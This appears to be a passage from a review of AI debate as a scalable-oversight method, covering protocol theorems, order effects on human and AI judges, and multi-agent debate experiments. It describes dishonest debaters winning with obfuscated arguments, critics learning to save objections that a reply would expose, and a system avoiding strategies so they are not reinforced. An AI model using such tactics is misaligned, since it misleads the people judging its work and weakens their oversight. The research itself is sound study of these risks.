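Barnes and colleagues kept the two roles as equal as they could, apart from the right to question a copy. They worried that speaking first or last might give an advantage, and that attacking a case might be easier than building one. They had also noticed that an honest debater did worse when limited to attacking a misleading framing of the problem. Under their rules, both debaters present a case at the same time, and then both raise objections. Each may concede or challenge an objection, and one of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round.

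Other protocols divide the work unequally. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use the term "cross-examination", but for a protocol in which Alice writes down every step of a computation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads the step's number, its two inputs and Alice's result. For a computation with about a million steps, she reads at most 23 bits, 20 to find the step and three to check it. For every problem that debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits she reads grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Again, this assumes Bob can find the error.

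### Flaws that neither debater can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know that she is wrong, because quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. Alice divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. One of these ten claims is false, but Bob doesn't know which. She then divides whichever range he challenges into ten smaller ranges and makes the same claim about each. If he guesses, the chance that the range he has chosen contains a factor is one in ten after the first round and one in 1,000 after the third.

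This is an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that it has a flaw somewhere, but neither can find it with a realistic amount of computation. Cross-examination can't expose the flaw because Alice doesn't know where it is. Under the rules of Barnes and colleagues, the judge accepts an argument if the opponent can't show where it fails, so Alice wins. If the judge instead rejected every argument that the opponent called too complicated, honest debaters would lose many cases that they should win.

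One solution, proposed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), is to have one debater, here Alice, commit first to a complete record of her reasoning, in steps small enough for a person to check. The other debater, Bob, looks for a faulty step, and the judge consults a human about that step. Alice can no longer just claim that a whole range contains no factors. She would have to write out a failed division for every number in it, which is as infeasible for her as finding the factors is for Bob.

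The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. If the problem takes T steps to solve, the honest debater needs at most a constant multiple of T log T steps, and the number of human judgements stays constant however large T is. The honest debater wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the result to human judgements that vary at random, if small changes in their probabilities don't change the answer much.

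These guarantees assume that there is a complete argument people could check if they had the time, and that the debaters can accurately predict what people would say about each step. The first assumption is more restrictive. An AI system that drafts a long contract would have to justify every clause in advance, even though the human might look at only one of the justifications. In the original form of debate, a debater had to develop only the part of the argument that the opponent challenged.

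### A prover and an estimator

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to keep that saving. Their second debater doesn't have to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, answers yes or no. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes.
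2. Alice says whether his probability is too high, too low or about right. She then divides the question into a few smaller claims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on each other.
4. A random draw from his probabilities decides which of the smaller claims count as true for now. Alice gains on average if the new probabilities contradict his previous one in the direction she predicted, and loses if they contradict it in the other direction.
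5. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process from step 2. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

In the factoring example, if all ten ranges are equally likely to contain the factor, Bob would say that the number is certainly not prime and that each range has a 10% chance of containing the factor. These probabilities are consistent. If Alice picks a range at random and says that Bob has underestimated her claim that the factor isn't there, her claim will be right nine times in ten, but Bob already gave it a 90% chance, so on average she gains nothing. Bob lost the older debate if neither of them could find the flaw, but here Alice has to find an error in Bob's probabilities, which she can't do.

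In the protocol, Alice speaks first in each round, and in training she also commits to a strategy before Bob adapts to it. The order in training matters because the proof builds Bob's strategy out of repeated calls to Alice's. Bob therefore needs only a limited multiple of her computing power. That multiple includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims in each round. The factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten.

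If the argument has d levels, an honest prover can secure an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on most questions, however much computing power the estimator has. For any prover, some estimator can limit her average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the proportion of questions she answers correctly. Against that estimator, a prover who is right 80% of the time gets at most about 80% of 1/ρ^(d+1), so training should favour an honest prover. These are averages, so the verdict in a single debate may still be wrong.

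The number ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to small errors. If each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that a majority do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that ρ is then 4, so a 1% chance of error in each study gives at most a 4% chance that the claim is wrong. For a proof whose ten steps must all be right, ρ is 10. With three levels, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows like ρ³, which is 64 for the drug and 1,000 for the proof.

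An honest prover needs an argument with low sensitivity ρ, and she must know the answers to all the smaller claims. If every argument she can find is too sensitive, she loses even though she is right, because Bob can defeat any of them by making each of his probabilities slightly too low. The guarantee against a dishonest prover doesn't need either assumption, so the protocol fails by rejecting true claims rather than accepting false ones.

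An earlier version of the paper defined sensitivity using conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers found and corrected the error and joined the paper as authors. The revised version appeared in July 2026.

Even the corrected theorem covers only part of what a developer would need. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has sketched a safety argument for an AI research assistant trained this way. It also assumes that training comes close to the best strategies, that the system doesn't avoid trying some strategies to keep them from being reinforced, and that the human judgements are mostly right. Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* reports the first full test of the protocol with language models and examines how its incentives can go wrong.

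### Saving the best point for last

In simpler training schemes, a proposer and a critic may each speak more than once before the judge decides. If the critic speaks last and is rewarded for winning, it may do better to save its best point for its final turn. D'Agostino and Seidmann give a similar example, in which Obama saves the 47% recording for his closing remarks. The PSPACE model avoids this problem because the judge can check the final statement herself. The problem arises when she needs the proposer's answer to see what is wrong with the criticism.

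Suppose a serious objection, valid or not, convinces the judge 80% of the time if nobody answers it. If the proposer can answer, a valid objection still convinces the judge 70% of the time, but an invalid one only 20%. Waiting until the last turn therefore gains the critic 10 percentage points with a valid objection and 60 with an invalid one, so the critic benefits most from delaying objections that a reply would expose. If late objections win more often, training will reinforce them even if the critic doesn't plan the delay.

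A judge who understood the critic's incentives could ask why it hadn't raised the point earlier, and give the point less weight. In training, she would have to do this consistently, because the critic learns from the verdicts judges actually give. If a human judge is impressed by surprising last points, the critic will learn to make more of them.

Many competitive debating formats address this problem by barring new arguments from the final speeches, and judges disregard any that are introduced. Speakers may still answer the other side and develop points they have already made. In AI training, the same rule would require the critic to put all its objections in its first critique, where the proposer can answer them.

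The rule depends on someone deciding what counts as new. Kovařík and Carey point out that a program can block a repeated string of words, but a judge has to recognise an old point in new words. Recognising a new point disguised as an old one is just as hard. A critic could learn to open with a long list of vague objections, such as "the sources may be unreliable", and fill in the details at the end. The judge could require each objection to be specific, but would then have to rule on that as well.

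The rule against new arguments can also keep the judge from hearing about a fatal error that the critic notices only while reading the proposer's reply. And if the proposer makes a new false claim in that reply, the critic needs new arguments to refute it, so the rule has to allow them or apply to the proposer too. Giving the proposer the last word wouldn't solve the problem, because the proposer would then have the same reason to save its best defence for the end.

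Another approach is to change who earns the reward. Irving and colleagues suggest using a different pair of agents for each step of a debate and having the judge decide which did better at that step. They wanted to free later agents from defending the mistakes of earlier ones, but the change would also leave the first critic no reason to save a point for its successor. However, the judge would have to assess statements from the middle of a debate, which can be much harder than seeing who won at the end, as it is in Go.

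## Experiments with human judges

To motivate their model, Glazer and Rubinstein asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine arguing in a public debate that education has improved in most of the world's capitals. An opponent has just proved that it has got worse in Bangkok. The student has equally solid evidence of improvement in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo and Brussels, but has time to present only one of these cities. Of 38 students, 50% chose Manila, and no other city was chosen by more than 21%. When the opponent cited Amsterdam instead, 78% of another 62 students chose Brussels.

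If 38 people each picked one of four cities at random, the chance that half or more would pick Manila is less than one in a thousand. The students may have assumed that education in nearby cities rises and falls together, though that would hardly explain the similar preference in the survey about two television channels. In the survey about the band, Glazer and Rubinstein also varied the order of the two replies and found that it made no difference.

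All these surveys asked which reply to give, not who had won. A student might choose Manila because switching to Brussels would look evasive, but give both replies the same weight as a judge. To test this, an experimenter would have to show judges finished exchanges, each in both orders, and ask who won. If judges insist on a neighbouring day in reply, the second speaker should win when the debaters cite Tuesday and Wednesday, whichever day comes first, and the first speaker should win when they cite Tuesday and Thursday. Position bias would favour the same speaker in both cases.

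### Debates about four detective stories

Liu and colleagues collected verdicts from 369 participants on debates based on four short detective stories with known solutions. The stories were about a missing football player, a diamond necklace, a briefcase and a school trophy. Language models wrote the debates, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The two sides took turns setting out the facts, then making their accusations, and finally rebutting each other without adding evidence. Each participant read one debate, but not the story behind it, and decided who was guilty. Participants earned a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer.

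Four of the 68 debates, one for each story, used unmodified speeches. In the other 64, a model had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a weakness in human judgment. The rewritten speeches kept returning to an opening point, contained fallacies, described ordinary facts in technical jargon, or were longer. The rewriting moved verdicts toward the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant on its own.

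Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it had swayed at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the other, so less carefully selected rhetoric might have a smaller effect. The longer speeches also contained an extra relevant reason, which a judge could reasonably have found persuasive. Only 30% of the people who read a rewritten debate could say afterwards which side had used the rhetoric. Those who could chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, but they were no better at finding the culprit, because distrusting the rewritten side helps only when that side is wrong, and it was right half the time.

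Speaking order seemed to matter more than rhetoric. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. In the plain debates, which 72 people judged, the figures were 75% and 32%. Across all the debates, judges sided with the first speaker about 61% of the time and identified the culprit only about half the time.

The side accusing the culprit opened every debate about the football player and the necklace, and none about the other two stories, so these figures can't show how much of the difference came from the order. For each story, the table gives the order, the accuracy of the 242 participants whose written explanations the researchers analysed, and two rough measures of difficulty.

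| Story | Who spoke first | Judges who were right | Website readers' guilty votes that went to the culprit | AI judges who were right in the plain debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing football player | Culprit's accuser | 72% | 84% | 3 of 6 |
| Diamond necklace | Culprit's accuser | 66% | 53% | 2 of 6 |
| School trophy | Innocent suspect's accuser | 51% | 86% | 5 of 6 |
| Missing briefcase | Innocent suspect's accuser | 29% | 58% | 3 of 6 |

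Judges did best on the two stories in which the true side opened. If order had no effect and some stories were easier to judge than others, this would still happen by chance one time in six, because there are six ways to choose which two of the four stories the true side opens, and one of them picks the two easiest. Liu and colleagues calculate a probability below one in a thousand, but they treat the 369 verdicts as independent, even though they come from only four stories, each judged by about 90 people.

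The stories differ in ways unrelated to order. The necklace story contains a physical clue, the marks the thief's high heels left in a carpet. Of the judges who relied mainly on physical evidence in that story, 85% were right, compared with 25% of the rest. The briefcase story has no such clue. Its detective rules out the innocent suspect because he forgot a passenger's name and became flustered, which a judge could easily dismiss.

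Judging by the two measures of difficulty, the order may still have mattered. The fourth column of the table uses votes from a website where readers try to solve the stories, counting only guilty votes for the two suspects in the debate. Readers found the trophy story the easiest of the four, yet only about half the human judges solved it when the wrong side opened. On average, neither the readers nor the AI judges did worse on the stories in which the true side spoke second. However, the readers had seen the whole story, and the AI judges may have had their own position bias, since they chose the second speaker in 15 of 24 verdicts.

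An experimenter could settle the question by letting each side open half the debates about every story and randomly assigning judges to the two versions. The two speeches in each stage could be swapped with little editing, because the accusations did not respond to each other and the models wrote each rebuttal against a fixed summary of the opponent's case. Any difference in verdicts between the two orders would then be position bias, since neither side would gain information by going second. With 369 judges divided evenly between the orders, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 15 points. The experimenter would need many more than these four stories to show that the result held for others.

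### The first word and the last word in court

Psychologists call an advantage for whatever comes first a primacy effect and an advantage for whatever comes last a recency effect. Mock trials with volunteer jurors have produced both.

In 1972, Laurens Walker, John Thibaut and colleagues varied whether mock jurors heard the prosecution or the defence first, and whether each side opened with its weakest or its strongest evidence. They found a recency effect in three of the four conditions, according to the review in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017). Thibaut and Walker later claimed that recency effects pervade criminal trials. In *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, Pennington (1982) objected that the earlier experiments did not reproduce courtroom procedure well enough. Pennington kept the structure of a criminal trial, changed the order of witnesses and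 testimony within it, and found a primacy effect.

Engel and colleagues ran two studies using the case of Hans H., an employee whose company accuses him of stealing from its safe. In the first, 221 people read the evidence online and could not go back to an earlier item. One version presented all five incriminating items before the three that pointed to innocence. The other roughly alternated between the two kinds and placed two incriminating items near the end. *Order as a Form of Persuasion* (Stetson University, 2022) quotes the researchers as reporting that 32% convicted when the incriminating evidence came first and 40% when the order was balanced. The evidence read last therefore seemed to count for more.

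With about 110 people hearing each version, chance would produce a gap of eight points roughly one time in five. The recency effect is more convincing because Engel and colleagues found it again in a second study with 332 participants. They conclude that the defendant should have the last word, as German law provides. Under US federal rules, the prosecution speaks first and last in closing arguments.

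Giving the defendant the last word may protect innocent people, but it didn't make the verdicts in this case more accurate. The researchers calculated that, given the evidence, Hans H. was more than 99.9% likely to be guilty. Most participants acquitted him in both versions, and more did so when the evidence in his favour came last.

Professional judges may show the same effect. Enescu and Kuhn (2012), in *Serial effects of evidence on legal decision-making*, sent a filmed mock trial to 1,831 Swiss criminal judges. Across versions, a forensic expert, an eyewitness and an alibi witness testified in every possible order. This design avoids the weakness of the detective-story experiment, because each witness appears equally often in each position. The verdicts again showed a recency effect.

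### When each effect appears

Part of the explanation is memory. *Ordering Proof* (Spottswood, 2015) describes experiments in which people heard a list of words and then tried to recall them. In one, they remembered more than 90% of the last words, about 65% of the first and about 40% of those in the middle. When experimenters put a break of ten or thirty seconds before the test, the advantage of the first words remained but that of the last words disappeared, because people can hold the last few words in mind only briefly and forget them when distracted.

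Jurors have to make sense of evidence as well as remember it, and an early explanation can affect how they interpret what comes later. This gives an advantage to whoever offers the first plausible story. For example, if the prosecution has already persuaded a juror that an employee was short of money, she may see his nervousness as a sign of guilt, whereas she may think nothing of it if she has first heard that he is shy.

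One experiment that Engel and colleagues review found both primacy and recency effects. Saul Kassin and colleagues showed mock jurors an ambiguous piece of evidence, with one side's explanation either before or after it. People who enjoy thinking hard were more influenced by an explanation that came before the evidence, while people who enjoy it less were more influenced by one that came after.

Having two opposing advocates may reduce the influence of a first impression. In another experiment that Spottswood describes, Thibaut, Walker and Allan Lind led half of the students to expect guilt by showing them repeated examples of criminal wrongdoing. All the students then heard the same facts about a new case, either from one neutral investigator or from two opposing advocates. Those who expected guilt resisted this bias better when they heard the advocates.

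The effect of order also depends on when jurors form their judgments. Qiao and Lagnado, at University College London, asked some of their 159 participants to judge guilt after each piece of evidence and others only at the end. They found a recency effect in the first group and no order effect in the second.

A juror who updates her belief after each item of evidence can favour the last item even if she applies the same rule to every item. Suppose she starts 50% sure of guilt, and each item moves her 30% of the way from her current belief toward certainty of guilt or innocence, depending on which it supports. If an incriminating item comes first, her belief rises to 65%, and an equally strong item for the defence then lowers it to 45.5%. In the opposite order, it falls to 35% and then rises to 54.5%. The last item has the larger effect both times because the first has moved her further from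 the certainty that the last supports. If she instead doubled the odds of guilt for the incriminating item and halved them for the defence item, she would return to 50% in either order.

The results on the timing of verdicts are not entirely consistent. Engel and colleagues expected that asking for a provisional verdict halfway through would tie people to their first impression and so produce more primacy. They asked about half of their participants for one, and it had no detectable influence on the order effect. They also describe a 1969 mock trial by Stone, in which jurors marked a tentative verdict after reading each side's case and showed a clear primacy effect. Every version of that trial then had a forceful closing speech for the prosecution, so it differed from the other experiments in more than the timing of the verdicts.

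Spottswood concludes that recency dominates when the evidence is hard to remember and jurors must decide at once, and primacy when the evidence is ambiguous and they have time to think. He expects primacy in most real trials, because lawyers repeat their main points and the jury hears instructions before it decides. His account fits the recency effect in the online case, where people saw each item once and could not look back. It would also predict an advantage for the first speaker in the detective-story debates, since those judges could reread earlier speeches. But he developed the account partly to explain a set of conflicting experiments, so the fact that it fits them is weak evidence for it.

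To reduce order effects, Spottswood proposes that a neutral person introduce the dispute and decide the order of the witnesses, putting neutral witnesses before strongly partisan ones. He wants a random selection of US federal courts to try this procedure so that researchers can compare the outcomes with those of ordinary trials. In such a test, unlike in the mock trials, the lawyers could respond to each other.

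### When the second side can respond

A typical mock trial presents fixed evidence in two orders, so it can measure jurors' position bias but not what a debater gains by adapting to an opponent. In D'Agostino and Seidmann's theorem, the second speaker's possible advantage comes from adapting. If jurors favour whoever speaks first while lawyers benefit from speaking second, a mock trial will detect only the jurors' bias.

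An early experiment shows how the effect of answering the other side can be mistaken for an effect of order. In 1962, Chester Insko gave mock jurors statements from the prosecution and the defence. Some statements presented only their own side's evidence, and others also discussed and dismissed the opposing evidence. According to Engel and colleagues' summary, the second statement had the advantage when only the second dealt with the opposing evidence. When the jurors knew from the start that the facts were in dispute, the first statement had the advantage if only the first dealt with the opposing evidence. In an ordinary debate, the second speaker is better placed to answer the other side, having already heard its case.

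Hearing the opponent first can also hurt the side that speaks second. In German trials, the prosecutor recommends a sentence before the defence does. In a 2005 article on the last word in court, Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack argue that this order puts the defence at a hidden disadvantage because of anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move toward a number heard earlier. A defence lawyer who would have asked for one year might ask for two after hearing the prosecutor demand four, so the judge hears two high numbers instead of one. Spottswood notes that Englich and her colleagues suggest giving defendants the first word instead.

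A perfectly rational debater could ignore a number the opponent has proposed, but a person may be unable to. Speaking last may therefore help a defendant when the court decides guilt but hurt him when it decides the length of his prison sentence.

### Whether debaters speak at all

Debate rules can also affect how much a judge hears. Dickson, Hafer and Landa (2008), in *Rules of Debate*, tested this with 165 people in a university laboratory. In each of 20 rounds, the participants formed groups of two debaters and a judge. The judge chose a whole number from 0 to 10. Her best choice was equally likely to be 0 or 10, but nobody knew which. One debater always wanted her to choose 0 and the other 10. Each of the three earned 100 tokens minus the square of the distance between her choice and their own best number.

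A debater could argue for his number or stay silent. An argument convinced the judge if the debater's number was the right one for her, and failed otherwise. In half of the sessions, the judge knew which debater had made a failed argument, so she could infer that the other debater's number was right. In the other half, she did not know which debater had made it, so she could not infer anything from a failed argument.

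A judge who has learned nothing does best by choosing 5, which earns each debater 75 tokens. The table shows what a debater can expect to earn in each situation if the judge makes the best use of what she knows.

| Who makes an argument | Average tokens if a failed argument tells the judge nothing | Average tokens if she can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither debater | 75 | 75 |
| Only this debater | 87.5 | 50 |
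| Only the opponent | 37.5 | 50 |
| Both debaters | 50 | 50 |

Suppose first that a failed argument gives the judge no information and the debaters must decide at the same time. Each debater does better by speaking, whatever the other does, so both speak and earn 50 tokens on average, although they would have earned 75 if both had stayed silent. The judge benefits, because the judge can always learn the right number from the two arguments together.

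If the debaters take turns until neither wants to add anything, a debater no longer gains by speaking, because he can expect an answer that leaves him with 50 tokens instead of 75. So both stay silent, and the judge has to guess. If the judge can learn from a failed argument, the debaters should stay silent under either rule, because even a single argument reveals the right number, whether or not it convinces her.

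Dickson and colleagues compared simultaneous and open-ended debates under both conditions and found that people's behaviour broadly matched these predictions. Debaters have a reason to stay silent in this game because the judge can compromise by choosing 5. In a trial, or any other debate that must end with a winner, the judge has no middle option, so debaters lose this reason to stay silent.

The experiment also doesn't show whether it is better to speak first or second, since either debater could reply for as long as he had an argument left. Dickson and colleagues modelled a debate with a fixed last speaker but did not test it in the laboratory. By the arithmetic in the table, a fixed last speaker would restore the incentive to argue when the judge learns nothing from a failed argument. The last speaker would gain by speaking even if his opponent had been silent, because nobody could answer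 him. The first speaker would expect this and speak too.

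## Experiments with AI judges and AI debaters

Unlike a juror, an AI judge can reread a debate in a different order with no memory of the first reading. AI debaters can argue the same question hundreds of times at little cost. Experimenters can therefore reverse the order of a debate in two ways, a swap and a rerun, which are easy to confuse.

In a swap, the experimenter shows the judge the same finished texts in the opposite order. Only the position of each text changes, so any consistent difference in the verdicts is position bias. In a rerun, the experimenter holds the debate again with the other side opening. The debaters write new arguments, and if they take turns, the side that opened before now reads its opponent's argument before writing its own. A difference between the two runs could come from position bias, a reply that better targets the opponent's argument, what the judge infers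 from that reply, or chance differences in wording. Only a rerun can reverse a sequential debate, since a reply makes no sense before the argument it answers.

### Two experiments that used both orders

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used swaps in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their debaters argued over questions about science-fiction stories, one defending the correct answer and the other a plausible wrong one. The debaters could read and quote the story, but the judge saw only their arguments, with genuine quotations marked. AI judges chose the correct answer 76% of the time, compared with 48% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Human judges reached 88%, compared with 60%.

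In each of the three rounds, both debaters wrote at the same time. Each saw a transcript with its own arguments first, so its place in the judge's copy couldn't affect what it wrote. The order could therefore be swapped without changing the arguments, and each AI judge read every debate in both orders.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used reruns. They drew 128 questions from each of nine collections, covering reading, mathematics, logic, science and questions with images, and used four AI judges of different strengths. On every kind of task, judges did better with debate than with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an answer the experimenters picked at random. Most judges also did better with debate than when answering alone if the answer depended on an article they hadn't seen, but that comparison gave mixed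 results on other tasks.

Kenton and colleagues reversed the order by generating new debates, so a changed verdict on one question could mean only that the arguments were better or worse. Swapping the order of the same arguments can reveal position bias in a single debate if the judge always gives the same verdict on an identical transcript. Generating new debates can reveal it only as an average over many.

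The two teams also arranged the answers differently when they used only one order. Kenton and colleagues learned from Khan's team that it had always put the correct answer first in those cases. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time when the correct answer comes first and 60% when it comes second. Testing only with the correct answer first gives an accuracy of 80%, while testing both orders gives the true average of 70%. A judge that always chose the first answer would score 100% on the first test and 50% when tested in both orders.

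Kenton and colleagues instead placed the correct answer at random. They found that adding the reverse order then made no significant difference to average accuracy, and concluded that randomising is enough. It is enough in the example because a random draw over 128 questions will usually put the correct answer first between 55 and 73 times, which would move the judge's measured accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points either way. An experimenter can remove even this error without extra work by putting the correct answer first in exactly 64 questions.

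### How AI judges show position bias

The order in which a prompt names the two sides can influence an AI judge even when the transcript stays the same. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, Liu, Liu and He (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 who had won debates between people on debate.org, where readers vote on the winner. An instruction after the transcript told the models to choose one of the two sides, and both models favoured whichever side it named second.

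The labels given to the two sides also affected verdicts. Liu, Liu and He assembled 1,300 debates in which each side had won half the time. When they called the sides A and B, GPT-3.5 gave the side opposing the motion 53% of its verdicts. When they called the sides 1 and −1, the figure rose to 76%. Swapping the order of the two texts would not remove this kind of bias if each debater kept its label.

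GPT-3.5 also favoured the side that spoke last. In the sample, the last speaker had won the readers' vote in half the debates, but GPT-3.5 chose the last speaker in 64% of them when the labels were A and B, and in 63% to 67% with the other labels. The speeches could not be reordered, because each answered the one before, so the last speakers may have argued better. Readers of the website seem to have thought so, since they sided with the last speaker about two thirds of the time in a larger set of 6,058 debates. Balancing the sample by readers' votes only partly separates bias from better argument, because those votes are a rough measure of who argued well.

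The swaps by Khan and colleagues avoid this difficulty. Of their AI judges, GPT-3.5-Turbo had the strongest position bias, while human judges of the same debates had little. GPT-4-Turbo was less confident on average when it reversed itself after a swap, but in 25% of these cases it stayed more than 98% confident. An experimenter therefore can't find the affected verdicts just by looking for low confidence.

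Kenton and colleagues found position bias more often in debate than in the other procedures. They recorded a choice of the first answer as 1 and the second as 2, so an unbiased judge would average 1.5. Showing the answers in both orders made this average less variable but didn't move it toward 1.5. This is expected, because a judge that picks the first answer 60% of the time averages 1.4 whichever answer comes first. Using both orders gives each answer the same help from the bias but doesn't make the judge less biased.

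The direction of the bias is hard to predict. Khan and colleagues give the example of choosing A over B, but GPT-3.5 leaned toward B in Liu, Liu and He's experiments. Irving and colleagues borrowed a correction from Go, where the second player receives a fixed number of extra points. This correction is hard to apply because the right number of points, and even the side that should receive them, could change with the model or the wording of the instruction.

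These judges are several generations old, but newer ones also show the bias. In the 2026 comparison of summaries, even the most consistent of the four judges changed its verdict on 24% of pairs when the order was swapped.

### When the debaters take turns

Kenton and colleagues also compared simultaneous debates with sequential ones, which they thought might favour the second debater. They found that judges were about equally accurate in both formats and concluded that the asymmetry is unimportant.

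Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, got a similar result with 100 school mathematics problems and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They measured how much more the judge believed a debater who argued for the correct answer than one who argued for a wrong answer. With two turns, this gap, converted into probabilities, was 69 percentage points in both simultaneous and sequential debates. With four turns, it was 71 points in simultaneous debates and 68 in sequential ones. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues caution that such simple problems may not need much debate.

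Neither result shows that the second debater had no advantage, because both concern how well the correct side did, not how well each speaking position did. Suppose the correct side wins 85% of debates when it speaks second and 65% when it speaks first. If it speaks second half the time, the judge is right in 75% of debates, the same as if the correct side won 75% in either position. But the second speaker wins 60% of debates instead of 50%. As with the circle rule in the five-aspect model, the order can change who wins without changing how often the judge is right.

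The measure that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used can miss such an advantage for a similar reason. It is the difference between the judge's belief in a debater when that debater defends the truth and when it defends a falsehood. If speaking second adds ten points to both figures, the difference stays the same.

Carro and colleagues counted wins by speaking position in their 2025 experiments. Four models debated 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, with a fifth, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. Each of the six pairs of models held 290 sequential debates. The second debater won significantly more than half of the debates in every pair except GPT-o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. With 290 debates, a share of wins has to reach about 56% to be statistically significant, so the second debater won at least that share in each of the other five pairs.

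Speaking second may not fully explain the second debater's advantage. Before each sequential debate, the model that would open chose which position to defend, and its opponent had to take the other. The experimenters told the models that the judge held views that conflicted with the opener's own beliefs, and the opener often chose the position that such a judge would favor. The real judge had no such views and was instructed to be objective. Openers therefore often argued against their own beliefs, and the models were less persuasive when they did.

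The opener's choice of position could give the second debater an advantage even if order had no effect. Across the 12 sequential debates on each question, the judge sided with the same position 86% of the time on average. If the more popular position wins 86% of debates regardless of order, and the opener picks the less popular one 60% of the time, the second debater wins 0.6 × 86% + 0.4 × 14%, or about 57% of debates, which would be a statistically significant advantage.

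Carro and colleagues had each model in a pair open once, but this doesn't control for order effects when both models choose the same position, because that position then goes first both times. A better test would fix which position each model defends and run the debate twice, with each side opening once.

The format also affected how the models ranked. GPT-o3 was the most persuasive debater in both formats, but GPT-4o came last in sequential debates and Gemini 2.0 Flash in simultaneous ones.

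### Debates without a judge

In many AI systems, several models discuss a question and then settle on an answer themselves. Unlike the debaters described so far, most of these models have no fixed conclusion to defend and can change their answers. Speaking order may therefore affect the conclusions they reach as well as the arguments they give.

Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, grouped one stronger model with two copies of a weaker one. The three models spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, and the majority answer in the last round became the group's answer. Xu and colleagues tested ten pairs of models on 798 multiple-choice questions. Each group debated every question twice, once with the stronger model speaking first and once with it speaking last.

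The measure of influence covers only questions on which the strong and weak models gave different answers when asked alone and the group settled on one of those two answers. The strong model's answer prevailed 79.8% of the time when that model spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. The group's accuracy changed much less, from 68.8% to 66.4%.

The two results are compatible because the influence figures cover only about 45% of the questions. A fall of 21 points on those questions means that the group chose a different answer from the strong model's on about nine more questions in every hundred, but it got only about two more wrong. In the other cases, the group must have exchanged one wrong answer for another, or gained as many correct answers as it lost. The weak models were sometimes right when the strong one was wrong. On its own, the strong model answered 62.3% of the questions correctly,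 fewer than the group did in either order.

Xu and colleagues then tried to help the strong model when it spoke last by telling it to be less agreeable. Its influence rose to 68.4%, recovering almost half of what it had lost, and accuracy rose to 68.1%. Telling it to be more agreeable lowered accuracy by about five points. When they made the strong model less agreeable and the weak ones more so, the strong model's influence rose further, to 71.4%, but accuracy fell to 67.2%, apparently because the weak models had been correcting some of its mistakes.

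The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of speaking first. A strong model that spoke last had to answer two others, the second of which had already heard the first, so it may have lost influence because it was outnumbered as well as because it spoke late. Its disadvantage was smaller when it was much more capable than the weak models. A debate between one strong and one weak agent would separate the effect of order from that of being outnumbered, but the agents would need a different way to settle disagreements.

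In *Beyond Inefficiency*, Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026) studied debates between two agents, each told to convince the other. The agent that spoke first won 68% or 69% of debates with LLaMA 3.1, 66% with GPT-OSS and 58% to 62% with Mistral, depending on which side it defended. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold link this advantage to the tendency of language models to agree with whoever they are talking to.

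Part of the advantage may come from how such a debate ends. The second agent is the first to hear an opposing argument, so it has the first chance to give in. Suppose two identical agents each give in after hearing three, four, five or six arguments, with equal probability. A quarter of the time, both agents have the same limit, and the opener wins because its opponent reaches that limit first. The opener also wins half of the remaining debates, for a total of 62.5%, even though its arguments are no more persuasive. These debates would last about eight turns on average, close to the eight or nine turns of the real debates in which neither agent was rude. An experimenter could remove this advantage by asking both agents privately, after each has spoken the same number of times, whether they have changed their minds.

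Other agents rarely change their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (September 2026), agents ended the debate with their initial answer in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases across six settings. Ordering one agent to disagree made Qwen3.8-27B endorse its earlier position much less strongly, but lowered its probability of choosing the same option by only 2.5 percentage points. If agents give their first answers independently and keep them, speaking order can have little effect on their final answers.

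Letting agents hear each other sooner doesn't necessarily change the discussion either. *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026) had three fairly small models forecast how 20 events would affect inflation. In one format they saw what others had said in the same round, and in another they saw only earlier rounds. The formats did not differ significantly in how often agents referred to each other, how varied their wording was or how far their forecasts converged. The study shuffled the speaking order and did not measure whose view prevailed, so it could have missed an advantage for one speaking position.

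### Why some results favour the first speaker and others the second

When a separate judge decides a debate, each debater keeps to its side whatever the other argues, and the judge reads the whole exchange before deciding. Without a judge, the debating agents decide the answer themselves, and an agent that hears another's answer before working out its own may simply adopt it. In the debates that Xu and colleagues ran, only the opening agent gave its first answer without hearing anyone else.

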